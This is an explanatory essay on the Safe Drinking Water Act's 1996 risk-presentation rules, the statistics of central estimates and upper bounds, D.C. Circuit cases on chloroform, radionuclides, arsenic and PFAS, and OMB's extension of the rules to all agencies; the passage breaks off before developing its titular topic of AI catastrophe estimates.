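# The Safe Drinking Water Act's rules for reporting risk, their spread to all US federal agencies, and the central estimate of AI catastrophe

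## What the 1996 Safe Drinking Water Act asks an agency to say about a risk

The Safe Drinking Water Act is the United States law under which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits contaminants in public water supplies. Congress passed it in 1974 and amended it heavily in 1986 and 1996. The 1996 amendments included rules on how EPA must describe a health risk when it issues a drinking-water standard. The agency has to name the population concerned, give the expected risk or a central estimate, give suitable upper or lower bounds, and set out the uncertainties and the studies for and against its figures. A companion clause tells EPA to rely on the best available peer-reviewed science. Together these provisions make up the SDWA principles. They began as a rule for one agency and one kind of hazard, but OMB's *Guidelines for Ensuring and Maximizing the Quality, Objectivity, Utility,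 and Integrity* (2002) later extended them to every federal agency, each of which had to adopt or adapt them. (OMB is the Office of Management and Budget, the part of the White House that reviews regulations.)

A central estimate is easy to supply when the available studies agree, but often they do not. In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), Nichols and Zeckhauser described an exercise in which decision analysts estimated the cancer risk from perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid. Although the analysts allowed only two values for each of three factors, their estimates differed by up to a factor of 35,000, and there was no scientific way at the time to tell which combination was best. Congress asked for a central estimate without defining it. When estimates differ this much, or even by a factor of a thousand, the choice of a central figure depends partly on statistics and partly on which mistakes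 an agency would rather make. The choice is even harder for risks with no record of past cases, such as a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI), to which experts assign probabilities that differ by orders of magnitude.

### The wording

The provisions are in section 300g-1(b)(3) of Title 42 of the U.S. Code. To the degree that an EPA action rests on science, subparagraph (A) requires the agency to use "the best available, peer-reviewed science" and supporting studies that follow sound and objective scientific practices. EPA must also use data gathered by accepted or best available methods, provided that the method is reliable enough for the kind of decision the agency is making. Because "best available" is a comparative standard, EPA can meet it with a thin literature when no better one exists, so the clause does not require the agency to wait for stronger evidence.

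Subparagraph (B) concerns presentation. Information on health effects must be "comprehensive, informative, and understandable", and in a public document supporting each regulation EPA must specify, "to the extent practicable":

1. "each population addressed by any estimate of public health effects";
2. "the expected risk or central estimate of risk for the specific populations";
3. "each appropriate upper-bound or lower-bound estimate of risk";
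4. each significant uncertainty that EPA identified while assessing the health effects, and the studies that would help to resolve it;
5. the peer-reviewed studies known to EPA that support, bear directly on or fail to support any estimate, and the method EPA used to reconcile inconsistencies in the data.

Several words in this list give EPA considerable discretion. The agency can report either the "expected risk," which in statistics means the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities, or a "central estimate," which has no settled meaning there. Congress set no confidence level for the bounds, and the word "appropriate" lets EPA choose them. The five items apply only to documents that support a regulation. A health advisory, which the Act treats separately from regulations, need only meet the general standard of being informative and understandable.

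The list governs disclosure, and EPA sets the limit under other paragraphs of the same section. It first chooses a goal, the level at which "no known or anticipated adverse effects" on health occur, with an adequate margin of safety. It then normally sets the enforceable limit as close to that goal as is feasible. When it proposes the standard, it also publishes a determination of whether the benefits justify the costs. The goal is meant to be cautious, but the central estimate matters most for that determination, because the U.S. Code requires an analysis of the health benefits "likely to occur" at each level under consideration.

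### Where the spread comes from

For most contaminants, nobody can observe the risk directly. The cancer risks that concern regulators are usually 1 in 10,000 or less over a lifetime, and Nichols and Zeckhauser noted that a risk that small may not be clearly detectable even in a very large population. Assessors therefore start with data from much higher doses, in laboratory animals or heavily exposed workers. They fit a curve that relates dose to the share of subjects who develop tumors (the dose-response function) and extend it down to the doses people get from tap water. This is called dose-response extrapolation, and assessors cannot determine the curve's shape at those low doses from the data.

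In the 1980s, EPA generally assumed a straight-line relationship between dose and risk at low doses, so that a thousandth of the dose carries a thousandth of the risk. In most rival models, risk falls faster than dose. Fitted to the same high-dose data, the straight-line model often gave estimates hundreds or thousands of times higher than the alternatives. Assessors also choose whether to convert an animal dose to a human one by body weight or by surface area. Using surface area gives a risk about 13 times higher when the data come from mice and about six times higher when they come from rats. The effects of such choices multiply, which can produce a range like the one for perchloroethylene.

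Chance also causes error in these estimates. Adam Finkel's *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989) gives the example of an experiment in which two of fifty rodents develop tumors. The best estimate of each animal's risk is 4 percent. If that were the true risk and a laboratory repeated the experiment a hundred times, about five of the repeats would produce five or more tumors, and anyone who saw only one of those would put the risk at 10 percent or higher. To allow for such chance error, an agency can report an upper confidence limit, which is a high value that the data do not rule out. EPA usually took the 95 percent upper limit for the slope of its line.

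All of this is uncertainty, meaning that a true value exists but nobody knows it. Variability, by contrast, is the actual difference among people in how much of a contaminant they take in and how readily it harms them, which more research can describe but not remove. Finkel's *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?*, a shorter version of his 1989 article, cited a survey of radon, a radioactive gas, in 5,000 Pennsylvania homes. The average level was about 10 picocuries per liter, but only about 20 percent of homes exceeded it, because a minority of very high readings pulled the average up. An agency that reports one figure for "the population" has to decide whether it describes the typical household or the average over all households. The statutory phrase "for the specific populations" helps a little, since it directs EPA to tie each figure to a named group, but people within that group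 can still differ widely.

### Mean, median and mode

A central estimate could be the median, the mode or the mean. The true risk is equally likely to be above or below the median. The mode is the single most likely value. The mean is the probability-weighted average, which is what "expected risk" denotes. All three are equal in a symmetrical bell curve, but risk estimates are rarely symmetrical. They come from multiplying uncertain factors, and the errors in a product tend to be ratios, so an estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The usual model is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve.

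Suppose a contaminant's lifetime cancer risk has a lognormal distribution with a median, m, of 1 in 100,000 and a 95th percentile of 1 in 10,000. The 95th percentile of a lognormal is m × e^(1.645σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the risk. Here the 95th percentile is ten times the median, so σ = ln 10 ÷ 1.645, or about 1.40. The mean is m × e^(σ²/2), or about 2.7 in 100,000, and the mode is m × e^(−σ²), or about 1.4 in a million.

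| Summary | Lifetime risk | Chance that the true risk is higher | Cases it implies among 10 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 1.4 in 1,000,000 | 92% | 14 |
| Median | 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 100 |
| Mean | 2.7 in 100,000 | 24% | about 270 |
| 95th percentile | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 1,000 |

The highest of the three "central" figures is about nineteen times the lowest, though all three are based on the same evidence. The gap grows quickly as uncertainty increases. In this example, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is a hundredfold. If it were a thousandfold, the mean would be about nine times the median and roughly 750 times the mode. Once the 95th percentile is more than about 220 times the median, the mean lies above the 95th percentile, so the "central" estimate is higher than the conventional upper bound. The mean then depends almost entirely on the far right tail, the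 part of the curve that analysts know least about and often set by assumption.

The mode, or "the most likely value," has its own weakness, which is that it changes with the choice of axis. If an analyst plots the logarithm of the risk instead of the risk itself, the peak of the curve moves to the median, even though the analyst's beliefs have not changed.

Can statistics pick the right one? Finkel argued that it cannot, because every summary contains a judgment about the cost of errors. Someone who reports the 95th percentile accepts a 95 percent chance of overestimating and a 5 percent chance of underestimating, and so behaves as though an underestimate were nineteen times as bad. Someone who reports the median treats the two errors as equally bad. The mode minimizes the chance of missing the true value, with no regard for the size or direction of the miss. The mean suits people who care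 about large errors more than small ones. (Strictly, the mean is the best choice when the cost of an error grows with its square. When the cost grows in simple proportion, and equally in both directions, the best choice is the median.)

Another argument for the mean does not depend on anyone's attitude to errors. To estimate how many cancers a standard will prevent on average, an economist has to multiply the population by the mean risk. Using the median or the mode instead gives a number that is too low on average. In the table, it is too low by a factor of 2.7 for the median and 19 for the mode. "Expected risk" is therefore much the stronger reading of the statutory phrase for benefit-cost analysis, though the median may be better for telling a household what its own risk probably is.

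### The quarrel over upper bounds

For a decade before 1996, EPA had mostly reported none of these three. Its 1986 guidelines for assessing carcinogens called for a plausible upper bound, a figure that the true risk almost certainly does not exceed. According to the guidelines, this bound was not necessarily "a realistic prediction of risk", and the true risk was unknown and might be as low as zero (quoted in Barnard, McClellan and Morgan, 2001, *The Time Has Come for Reconsidering the Role of Generic Default Assumptions*). EPA reported a bound because, under uncertainty, it preferred to err on the side of safety.

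Nichols and Zeckhauser, both then at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government, thought this policy could leave the public less safe. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and the assessor uses twice the expected value of each, the estimate is 32 times the expected risk. Uniform exaggeration would be tolerable because regulators could still rank hazards correctly, but the exaggeration varies. If substance A is twice as risky as substance B, but assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten, B appears two and a half times as risky as A. An agency that acts on these estimates would control the wrong substance.

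Their real example was EPA's 1985 decision to cut the lead in gasoline. Critics feared that refiners would replace the lead with more benzene, a carcinogen. EPA had estimated benzene's risk by drawing a straight line from workers exposed to several hundred parts per million down to ambient air at a few parts per billion, and had applied the result to the whole population. It had estimated lead's effects only from studies at or near current exposures, and counted deaths from heart disease only among white men aged 40 to 59, the group with the best data. The benzene total was therefore near a maximum, while the lead total was close to a minimum. Lead still came out far worse, and EPA went ahead, but Nichols and Zeckhauser did not expect such comparisons to lead to the right decision every time. They thought the practice generally led to too much effort on carcinogens, where knowledge was poorest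 and the upper bounds therefore highest, and too little on better-measured dangers such as car accidents.

They proposed using the expected value. If one set of assumptions gives a risk of 1 in 100,000, another gives 1 in 10,000, and scientists give the first a 90 percent chance of being right, the expected risk is about 2 in 100,000. That is a fifth of the upper figure and nearly twice the most likely one. They defended this approach against the intuition that an uncertain risk is worse than a known one of the same average size. In their example, chemical A gives its users a yearly cancer risk of 1 in 10,000, while chemical B has a 95 percent chance of being harmless and a 5 percent chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. A person exposed to B therefore has a 1 in 20,000 chance of cancer, half that of A, and the possible outcomes are the same for both chemicals. Many people would still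 choose A to be safe.

That argument is hard to fault for one person choosing once, but it is less complete for a whole society, because everyone who uses B shares the same bad luck. A brings a steady toll, while B brings a small chance of a toll ten times larger. Nichols and Zeckhauser knew this objection, which people then raised mainly about nuclear power. They doubted that a thousand deaths at once are worse than a thousand separate deaths, and added that if they are, policy makers should openly give them more weight and leave the probabilities alone. This keeps the estimate undistorted, but it also means that a policy maker can't tell from the expected figure alone which kind of risk she faces. That is a reason to report the bounds next to it.

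Finkel, then at the research institute Resources for the Future, answered the critics of conservative estimates in 1989. He conceded their point about ranking, that some worst cases are worse than others and a uniform rule of caution hides the difference, but he disputed that EPA's bounds were as extreme as people said. A popular argument held that if each of five components has only a 5 percent chance of being too low, the chance that their product is too low is 0.05 to the fifth power, about 1 in 3 million. Finkel pointed out that this counts only the cases in which all five are too low together, although a single large underestimate can outweigh several overestimates. For three lognormal components, the product of the 95th percentiles is at about the 99.8th percentile of the combined distribution, which leaves a 1 in 500 chance that it is too low. His comparison of that figure with 1 in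 3 million exaggerates the error, since the second number is for five components. For three, the faulty shortcut gives 1 in 8,000, which is wrong by a factor of about sixteen. His objection also does not apply to the 32-fold example of Nichols and Zeckhauser, who had compared their product with the expected value and made no claim about percentiles.

His argument about the mean is stronger. In a lognormal distribution with a median of 10 and an uncertainty of a factor of 25 either way, which he called rather modest, the mean is about 36.5, the mode 0.75 and the 95th percentile 141. When three components are each uncertain by a factor of 100, the mean of their product exceeds its 95th percentile, so an agency that switched from that percentile to the expected risk would have to raise its estimate. The remedy Nichols and Zeckhauser proposed might therefore not lower estimates where uncertainty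 is greatest. The two sides disagree more about the shape of the right tail than about principle. The mean falls well below the upper figure when there are two candidate models and the worse one has a 10 percent weight, but it may not when the distribution is a broad lognormal.

Finkel also doubted that a best estimate is more stable than an upper limit. He reworked a critic's hypothetical comparison of two laboratories whose results differ by a single tumor. The best-fitting curves gave risks of about 1 in 1.7 million and 1 in 10,000, a 174-fold difference, while the upper confidence limits differed by 25 percent. The standard method also left out factors that would raise the estimated risk, including the vapor people inhale from contaminated water in the shower and the variation in human susceptibility. As a check on the whole method, he cited a study of 23 substances with both animal and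 human data. The animal-based estimates agreed with the human evidence on average, with outliers in both directions. This is decent evidence against a large, systematic exaggeration of potency, though the substances were ones scientists had reason to study in people, not a random sample.

The part of the dispute about rival theories bears most directly on the thousandfold spread. Some scientists held that dioxin, a toxic by-product of combustion, has a threshold dose below which it causes no cancer, and others preferred the straight-line model. In a 1987 draft, EPA proposed lowering its estimate of dioxin's potency by a factor of seventeen, on the grounds that the new value lay near the midpoint between the two models' predictions. Finkel objected that no chemical has half a threshold, so the average describes a state of the world that nobody believes in. He added that the average depends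 on weights that assessors assign subjectively and may never publish, and that if each new theory moves the average, interested parties gain by producing doubtful ones. Nichols and Zeckhauser could answer that an expected value guides decisions and need not describe a possible world, just as families can average 1.9 children though no family has 1.9. That answer works if the weights are explicit and defensible. But EPA's second draft, in 1988, kept the seventeenfold reduction and justified it differently, which suggests that EPA may not have started from the weights.

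Congress directed the National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science, to review EPA's methods, and the council published *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* in 1994. According to Barnard and colleagues, the committee found that EPA relied heavily on default assumptions and advised it to adopt principles for choosing them and for departing from them. The members debated at length but could not agree on the principles. In separate appendix papers, Finkel argued for "plausible conservatism," and Roger McClellan and Warner North argued for fuller use of the scientific data. (McClellan, a former head of the Chemical Industry Institute of Toxicology, also co-wrote the 2001 article, a polemic against EPA's defaults.) The committee did agree on disclosure. It concluded that the official making the decision should choose how cautious to be, but might be "operating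 in the dark" unless assessors calculated the uncertainty. It recommended formal uncertainty analysis and attention to errors in both directions.

Finkel had reached much the same conclusion in 1989, when he proposed replacing single figures with full probability distributions. A reanalysis of methylene chloride, a solvent once commonly used to decaffeinate coffee, shows how this can change a risk estimate. EPA had cut its estimate of the solvent's potency about ninefold, based on a new model with 46 biological parameters, each fixed at its best value. Two government scientists let the parameters vary over plausible ranges and found that a 95th-percentile estimate would, by Finkel's account, have been 1.5 times higher than EPA's original figure.

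### How the wording became law

By the mid-1990s both the White House and Congress had taken up the complaint about exaggerated risks. In January 1996 OMB issued an interagency committee's statement of best practices for analyzing regulations. It called for probability distributions and, in the passages that Barnard and colleagues reproduced, warned agencies against "unstated or unsupported preferences for protecting public health" in their data and models. The House of Representatives had already gone further in February 1995, when it passed H.R. 1022, a bill that would have set rules for risk assessment across the health, safety and environmental agencies, including a requirement for best estimates. The Senate passed no counterpart and the bill died. *Who's Exaggerating?*, published in Discover by the director of health standards at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, disputed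 the charge from Congress that risk experts are overcautious.

Drinking water was the only field in which such a reform passed, and Zarkin (2014), in *Unique Pollution Control Politics?*, attributed this to the industry involved. The Act regulates water suppliers rather than polluters, and more than three-quarters of the suppliers are public or non-profit bodies. The suppliers, the states and EPA had all come to object to the cost of the program. The 1986 amendments had ordered EPA to regulate a fixed list of contaminants on a timetable: at least nine within a year, at least forty within two, and the rest within three. Senator Dirk Kempthorne of Idaho told a hearing that people in his state thought the program "preoccupied with smaller and smaller parts per billion". Environmental groups wanted a stricter law, and in 1993 contaminated tap water caused a public health crisis in Milwaukee,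 which made it hard to defend simply weakening the Act. That same year, EPA proposed a more scientific procedure for choosing contaminants, and Senator Max Baucus of Montana introduced a bill to set priorities by risk. He presented it as a way to get more health protection for less money, an argument both camps could accept.

The amendments became law on August 6, 1996. In their opening findings, Congress described risk assessment "based on sound and objective science" and benefit-cost analysis as important tools for making drinking-water rules more efficient. The five disclosure items read as a compromise in the argument over upper bounds. Critics of EPA's practice got a central estimate in the documents behind every new standard, while its defenders kept the upper bounds and a health goal with a built-in margin of safety. The fourth and fifth items follow a principle that the National Research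 Council's divided committee had been able to agree on, that officials and the public should see the uncertainty whatever they then decide to do about it. But the amendments didn't specify which average to use. Under the text, EPA could report the risk from the contaminant in the table as 1.4 in a million, 1 in 100,000 or 2.7 in 100,000, and call any of them the central estimate.

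## How the rule worked in drinking-water standards and in court

A company, city or state that objects to a drinking-water standard can ask the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to set it aside. Because the SDWA principles are part of the statute, the challenger can argue that EPA violated them. The principles require EPA to use the best available science and to present risk in a specified way, and the court has said much more about the first requirement.

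A drinking-water standard has two numbers, a health goal (formally the "maximum contaminant level goal") and an enforceable limit (the "maximum contaminant level"). For a carcinogen, the goal depends mainly on the shape of the dose-response curve. It is zero if any dose carries some risk, but can be higher if the chemical is harmless below some threshold. Suppliers have to meet only the limit, and since 1996 EPA may set a looser limit than is feasible if the benefits of the feasible one would not justify its costs. The size of the risk, and so the central estimate, matters mostly for the limit.

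### Chloroform

Chlorine kills microbes in drinking water and leaves chloroform as a by-product. EPA classed chloroform as a probable human carcinogen because it caused tumors in rodents, and in 1994 proposed a health goal of zero. The agency had no data pointing to a safe threshold, so it applied its usual assumption that risk rises in a straight line from zero dose.

A panel of experts under EPA's auspices then concluded that chloroform probably causes cancer above a certain range of doses but not below it. The chemical appeared to cause cancer by killing cells, which the body then replaces by rapid growth, rather than by damaging DNA directly. In March 1998 EPA accepted this and calculated that a threshold would imply a goal of 600 parts per billion based on cancer alone, which included a thousandfold margin below the highest safe dose implied by the animal studies. Chloroform harms the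 liver at lower doses, so EPA proposed a goal of 300 parts per billion. But the final rule, issued that December, returned the goal to zero. EPA said it still believed the science behind the threshold was well founded but wanted to consult its Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside scientists, before abandoning a long-held policy. It could not finish doing so before Congress's deadline.

Chlorine and chemical manufacturers sued, and the D.C. Circuit set the goal aside in *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. E.P.A.* (2000). EPA had argued that a goal above zero would set a precedent. The court replied that only the result was new, since EPA's own guidelines already called for dropping the straight-line assumption when the evidence contradicted it. The court also held that EPA could not wait for the Science Advisory Board, because the statute requires the best evidence available at the time of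 the decision, and the possibility that later evidence will contradict it "will always be present". Calling the goal interim did not exempt EPA either, because the clause covers any agency action that rests on science.

EPA also maintained that the goal had no practical effect because the enforceable limit stayed the same. But health goals can influence how thoroughly companies must clean up hazardous waste sites, so the companies had good reason to care which model EPA used. At one site, EPA had set a chloroform target of 6 parts per billion, the level at which the straight-line model gave a cancer risk of one in a million. At 300 parts per billion, the straight-line model gives a risk of fifty in a million, while the threshold model gives no cancer risk.

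Another argument concerned uncertainty about how much of people's chloroform exposure comes from drinking water. EPA had assumed 80 percent but was considering 20 percent, which would have lowered the goal to 70 parts per billion. Its lawyer conceded that a goal based on the science would lie between 70 and 300. The D.C. Circuit said this uncertainty might have justified choosing the lowest number in that range, but could not justify a number outside it. The science clause therefore let an agency choose the protective end of a plausible range rather than the middle, as long as its own evidence supported that range.

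On the day of oral argument, the Science Advisory Board released a draft report supporting the threshold. Two weeks later, EPA asked the court to vacate the zero goal. The court wrote an opinion anyway, since EPA had not promised to adopt a goal above zero. EPA then removed the zero goal from its regulations, and in 2006 it set a goal of 70 parts per billion.

The court clearly enforced the science clause, but the facts made the case unusually easy. The manufacturers accepted the straight-line assumption as a default, and EPA itself had concluded that the assumption did not fit chloroform, so the judges did not have to choose between rival experts.

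### Radium, uranium and the missing central estimate

A harder dispute followed three years later. In December 2000 EPA issued limits for radionuclides, materials that give off radiation as they decay. It kept its 1976 limit for radium, 5 picocuries per liter, although it had proposed in 1991 to raise that limit to 20. It also kept the 1976 limits for a group of more than 160 other radioactive substances, called beta and photon emitters, and set a first limit for uranium, at 30 micrograms per liter. According to the Department of Justice (2003), EPA expected better radium monitoring to improve protection for 420,000 people and the uranium limit to do so for another 620,000.

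The city of Waukesha, Wisconsin, which faced large costs for removing radium from its water, challenged the rule together with nuclear and mining trade associations. Their scientific case relied on evidence from women who had painted luminous watch dials in the early twentieth century and swallowed radium when they shaped their brushes with their lips. The dial painters' bone cancers suggested that risk rises with the square of the dose, so a tenth of the dose would carry a hundredth of the risk, and the small amounts in tap water would pose almost none. EPA instead used a model in which risk rises in proportion to dose, based largely on data from survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

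Nobody knew how much radium the painters had swallowed, and few of them had received low doses. EPA said the lack of low-dose data could create the illusion of a threshold. The bomb survivors were a large population with reasonably well-established doses, a good control group and decades of follow-up, but their exposure was mostly external and not limited to radium. The challengers conceded that EPA's observations about the data might be accurate and argued mainly that the bomb studies had problems too.

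In *City of Waukesha v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2003), the D.C. Circuit upheld the whole rule. The court gives an agency "an extreme degree of deference" on scientific data within its expertise, and rejects a model only if it has no rational relationship to the data. EPA had explained why it preferred the bomb studies, had used the dial painters' data to adjust parts of its model, and had submitted the method to its Science Advisory Board. The court said the chloroform case was different because EPA had acted against its own findings in that case, whereas it still believed that no dose of radium or uranium was free of risk.

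The challengers also invoked the presentation duties, which the court addressed in two footnotes. One footnote concerned EPA's duty to explain how it reconciled inconsistent data. The challengers said EPA had dropped corrections for leukemia and head cancer that it had made to its older model in 1991. EPA answered that the new model included them, and the challengers then complained that EPA's documents had not made this clear. The court found the two models consistent, noted that nobody had raised the issue in comments to the agency, and concluded that EPA had nothing to reconcile.

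The other footnote concerned the central estimate. The challengers argued that EPA had broken the Act by failing to specify "an upper bound, lower bound, and central risk estimate", and by failing to show what results other methods would give with the dial painters' data. The D.C. Circuit did not decide this argument, holding that the challengers had waived it because they mentioned it only summarily in their opening brief and first explained it comprehensibly in their reply. Although the court said in general terms that EPA complied with the Act, it did not rule that EPA had given an adequate central estimate, or that the agency could do without one. The judges also did not say that the presentation duties are unenforceable, and their willingness to consider the complaint about inconsistent data suggests, if anything, that they thought a properly argued claim could succeed.

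In 1976 EPA believed that its limits for beta and photon emitters all corresponded to the same lifetime cancer risk, 5.6 in 100,000. Its newer model gave a different risk for each substance. All but ten of the limits still carried a risk below 1 in 10,000, the upper end of the range EPA regarded as acceptable, and none of those ten substances was likely to turn up in drinking water. The challengers wanted EPA to recalculate the limits to give equal protection. The court replied that the science could make equal protection possible without requiring it, and that the choice was a policy judgment for EPA. The Act also requires any revision of a standard to maintain or improve the protection of health. The court accepted EPA's view that this means the protection a limit actually provides, even if EPA believed the risk was greater when it set the limit. A lower central estimate is therefore not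 enough, by itself, to justify loosening an existing limit.

For uranium, which had no earlier limit, EPA did have to compare benefits with costs. It analyzed limits of 20, 40 and 80 micrograms per liter, then chose 30 and estimated the effects mostly by interpolation. The challengers argued that EPA should have gone on to 40, because raising the limit from 20 to 30 saved $45.2 million and raising it from 30 to 40 would save another $64.1 million. They had left out the additional cancers. On EPA's figures, tightening the limit from 40 to 30 cost less per cancer case avoided than tightening it from 30 to 20, which favored stopping at 30. EPA had also concluded that the danger to the kidneys rose substantially above 30. Its evidence came mainly from rats, and the court thought it reasonable to take "the risk-averse approach" when the data were uncertain.

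### Arsenic: a range without a middle

The arsenic rule of January 2001 tested the presentation duties more severely, because EPA had to estimate how many cancers the rule would prevent, and the estimate depended heavily on its assumptions. The rule cut the limit from 50 micrograms per liter to 10 and affected systems serving about 13 million people. EPA set the health goal at zero. It judged that suppliers could feasibly reach 3 micrograms, but used its new power to set a looser limit because of cost.

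Most of the evidence came from villages in southwestern Taiwan where people had drunk heavily contaminated well water. EPA estimated that a limit of 10 would prevent about 37 to 56 cases of bladder and lung cancer a year in the United States, and a limit of 3 about 57 to 138. The ends of each range came from different assumptions about exposure, including whether to allow for the arsenic that the villagers took in through food and cooking water, so the ranges were not confidence intervals. If the villagers also got arsenic from those sources, each unit was less dangerous than their drinking water alone suggested, and the lower figure was nearer the truth. For each set of assumptions, EPA multiplied the average risk across the exposed population by the number of people in it. "Central" therefore meant a mean over people who differ in how much they drink and how much arsenic their water contains.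 EPA did not assign probabilities to the two sets of assumptions, so it did not produce a single expected number of cases.

EPA valued the cancers prevented at roughly $140 million to $198 million a year and estimated annual costs of about $180 million to $206 million, so the quantified benefits fell short of the costs over most of the range. The agency concluded that the benefits justified the costs once it considered the illnesses it could not quantify.

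A new administration then suspended the rule and asked the National Research Council to review the science. The council's *Arsenic in Drinking Water* (2001) estimated a considerably higher risk than EPA had. Its figures for bladder and lung cancer together come to about 37 extra cases per 10,000 men and 30 per 10,000 women who drink water with 10 micrograms of arsenic per liter over a lifetime. Even the lower figure is thirty times the 1 in 10,000 that EPA had treated as the upper end of the acceptable range for radionuclides.

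Much of the change came from two modeling choices. EPA had compared the Taiwanese villages only with one another, while the council's committee also compared them with a wider population in the region that had little arsenic in its water. The committee also assumed that arsenic multiplies a population's existing cancer rate, and applied this to the higher American rates. Its figures were maximum-likelihood estimates, the values that best fit the data under the chosen model, so they were "central" in a different sense from EPA's. They did not reflect the chance that the model itself was wrong. In October 2001 EPA kept the limit of 10, which shows that a large increase in the estimate need not change a decision that also depends on cost.

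The State of Nebraska and several water systems sued over the arsenic rule. In June 2003 the appeals court unanimously upheld the rule and found the Act constitutional, according to *Court Upholds Federal Arsenic-in-Tap-Water Rule Against State and Industry Lawsuit* (2003) by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that had joined the case on EPA's side. The challenge concerned Congress's power to regulate local tap water, so the judges did not have to decide whether two sets of assumptions with no stated middle amount to a central estimate.

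### PFAS

EPA's presentation was closer to the statutory wording in April 2024, when it set the first national limits for six PFAS, a family of long-lasting fluorinated chemicals. The limit is 4 parts per trillion each for PFOA and PFOS, the two best-studied PFAS, and 10 each for PFHxS, PFNA and HFPO-DA (often called GenX). For mixtures of those last three and the sixth chemical, PFBS, the rule uses a hazard index. A supplier divides each chemical's concentration by a level that EPA considers safe, and the sum of these ratios may not exceed 1.

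For the economic analysis, EPA ran a computer simulation thousands of times, drawing new values for the uncertain inputs each time. It reported the mean of the results as the expected value, along with the 5th and 95th percentiles, which reflected only the uncertainties included in the simulation. The expected benefits that EPA could quantify were about $1.55 billion a year, with an interval from roughly $0.9 billion to $2.3 billion. The expected costs were also about $1.55 billion, less than $1 million away from the benefits. The interval for the benefits extends further above the mean than below it, so their median was probably somewhat lower, and a comparison of medians might well have shown a small net cost. EPA did not depend on this comparison alone, since it also counted benefits that it could not express in money.

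Water suppliers and chemical companies challenged the rule in *American Water Works Association v. EPA*. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Court Hears Arguments on PFAS Drinking Water Limits* (2026), an article by a law firm that advises companies on PFAS, the water association argued that the science did not support the limits and that EPA had failed to consider studies that contradicted the ones it cited. Chemours, a chemical manufacturer, brought a separate scientific challenge to the regulation of HFPO-DA. These arguments resemble Waukesha's more than the chloroform manufacturers', because the challengers are asking the court to find fault with EPA's reading of disputed evidence. The precedent of the radionuclides case makes such a challenge difficult to win if EPA has explained its choice.

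The rule's weaker point may be its procedure. Under the Act, EPA first decides whether to regulate a contaminant and then how. For some of the PFAS, it proposed the decision to regulate and the standards at the same time, so people had to comment on the standards before they had seen EPA's final reasons for regulating. EPA itself made this complaint after the administration changed in 2025. It continued to defend the limits for PFOA and PFOS, but in September 2025 it asked the court to vacate the rest of the rule. The court refused on January 21, 2026, saying the merits were "not so clear as to warrant summary action", according to the National Law Review's *PFAS Drinking Water Rule Not Vacated (Yet)* (2026). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Rejects EPA's Bid To Partially Vacate PFAS Drinking Water Rule* (2026) linked the refusal to an earlier ruling, *NRDC v. Regan*, that limits EPA's ability to withdraw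 a decision to regulate.

EPA then tried to achieve the same result by issuing new rules. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*, the court refused in March 2026 to pause the disputed part of the case while EPA did so. On May 18 EPA proposed to rescind the standards for PFHxS, PFNA, HFPO-DA and the mixtures, and to give suppliers two more years, until 2031, to meet the limits for PFOA and PFOS. The comment periods on both proposals closed on July 20.

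The court heard the case on September 18. The judges repeatedly asked what harm the combined procedure had done, since the challengers had still been able to comment. EPA conceded that its sequence had been improper for certain PFAS and said it had waived any argument that the error was harmless. The judges questioned whether EPA could waive it, because the law on agency procedure requires courts to consider whether an error caused prejudice. They also discussed whether EPA had enough data on where the chemicals occur. According to the National Law Review account, they resisted the idea that a contaminant must be present nationwide and asked whether EPA had a reasonable basis for acting on the evidence it had. The firm expected the limits for PFOA and PFOS to survive, thought the others might not, and did not expect a decision for at least a month. The 2024 standards remain in place until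 the court rules or EPA completes its new rules.

None of the decisions so far in these four disputes struck down a standard because its central estimate was missing or badly chosen. The court set aside only one provision for breaking the SDWA principles, the chloroform goal, and it relied on the science clause. A party that wants a ruling on the central estimate would have to raise the issue in its comments to EPA and argue it fully in its opening brief, which Waukesha and its allies failed to do. It would then have to address the qualifier "to the extent practicable", and probably explain how a different estimate could have led EPA to a different limit. That would be hard for a limit like radium's, which EPA could not have raised on a lower risk estimate alone. It might be easier for a new standard whose expected benefits and costs are nearly equal.

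## How the White House budget office extended the rule to every agency in 2002

By the time the D.C. Circuit ruled on radium and arsenic in 2003, OMB had extended the SDWA principles beyond EPA, telling all agencies that analyze risks to adopt or adapt them. Congress never voted on that extension. OMB based it on section 515 of an appropriations law that President Clinton signed on December 21, 2000, and section 515 does not mention drinking water or risk assessment.

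Section 515, also called the Information Quality Act or the Data Quality Act, is two paragraphs long. It directed OMB to issue guidelines by September 30, 2001, for "ensuring and maximizing the quality, objectivity, utility, and integrity of information" that agencies disseminate. Under those guidelines, each agency had to issue its own guidelines within a year, let "affected persons" get information corrected if it didn't meet the guidelines, and report the complaints to OMB. Congress did not define quality, objectivity, utility or integrity. The provision, which Representative Jo Ann Emerson of Missouri added to the bill, passed without hearings or floor debate. The Center for Effective Government noted in *Background on Data Quality Guidelines* that this left little evidence of what Congress intended apart from the text.

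McGarity, Shapiro and colleagues, in *Truth and Science Betrayed* (2005), traced the law to Jim Tozzi, a former OMB official turned lobbyist whose most prominent client was the tobacco industry. In 1990 EPA had released a draft risk assessment that called second-hand smoke a known human carcinogen. EPA was not regulating indoor smoke, but the industry feared that the document would encourage others to ban smoking in public places. Tozzi wanted a way to contest such information even when no regulation accompanied it. This account comes from opponents who wanted the law repealed, but the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness, which Tozzi founded, confirmed part of it when it claimed "a leading role in passage of the Act" in *CRE Comments on Proposed Data Quality Guidelines* (2002).

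### From a suggestion to a duty

John Graham, who ran OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), was in charge of the guidelines. He had founded the industry-funded Harvard Center for Risk Analysis. In a memorandum of September 20, 2001, *Presidential Review of Agency Rulemaking by OIRA*, he recommended "that each agency consider adopting or adapting" the SDWA standards for scientific information about risk, as quoted by McGarity and colleagues. According to the Center for Effective Government, he added that OIRA would look more favorably on proposals that used them. Agencies had reason to listen because OIRA has to clear their major health, safety and environmental rules.

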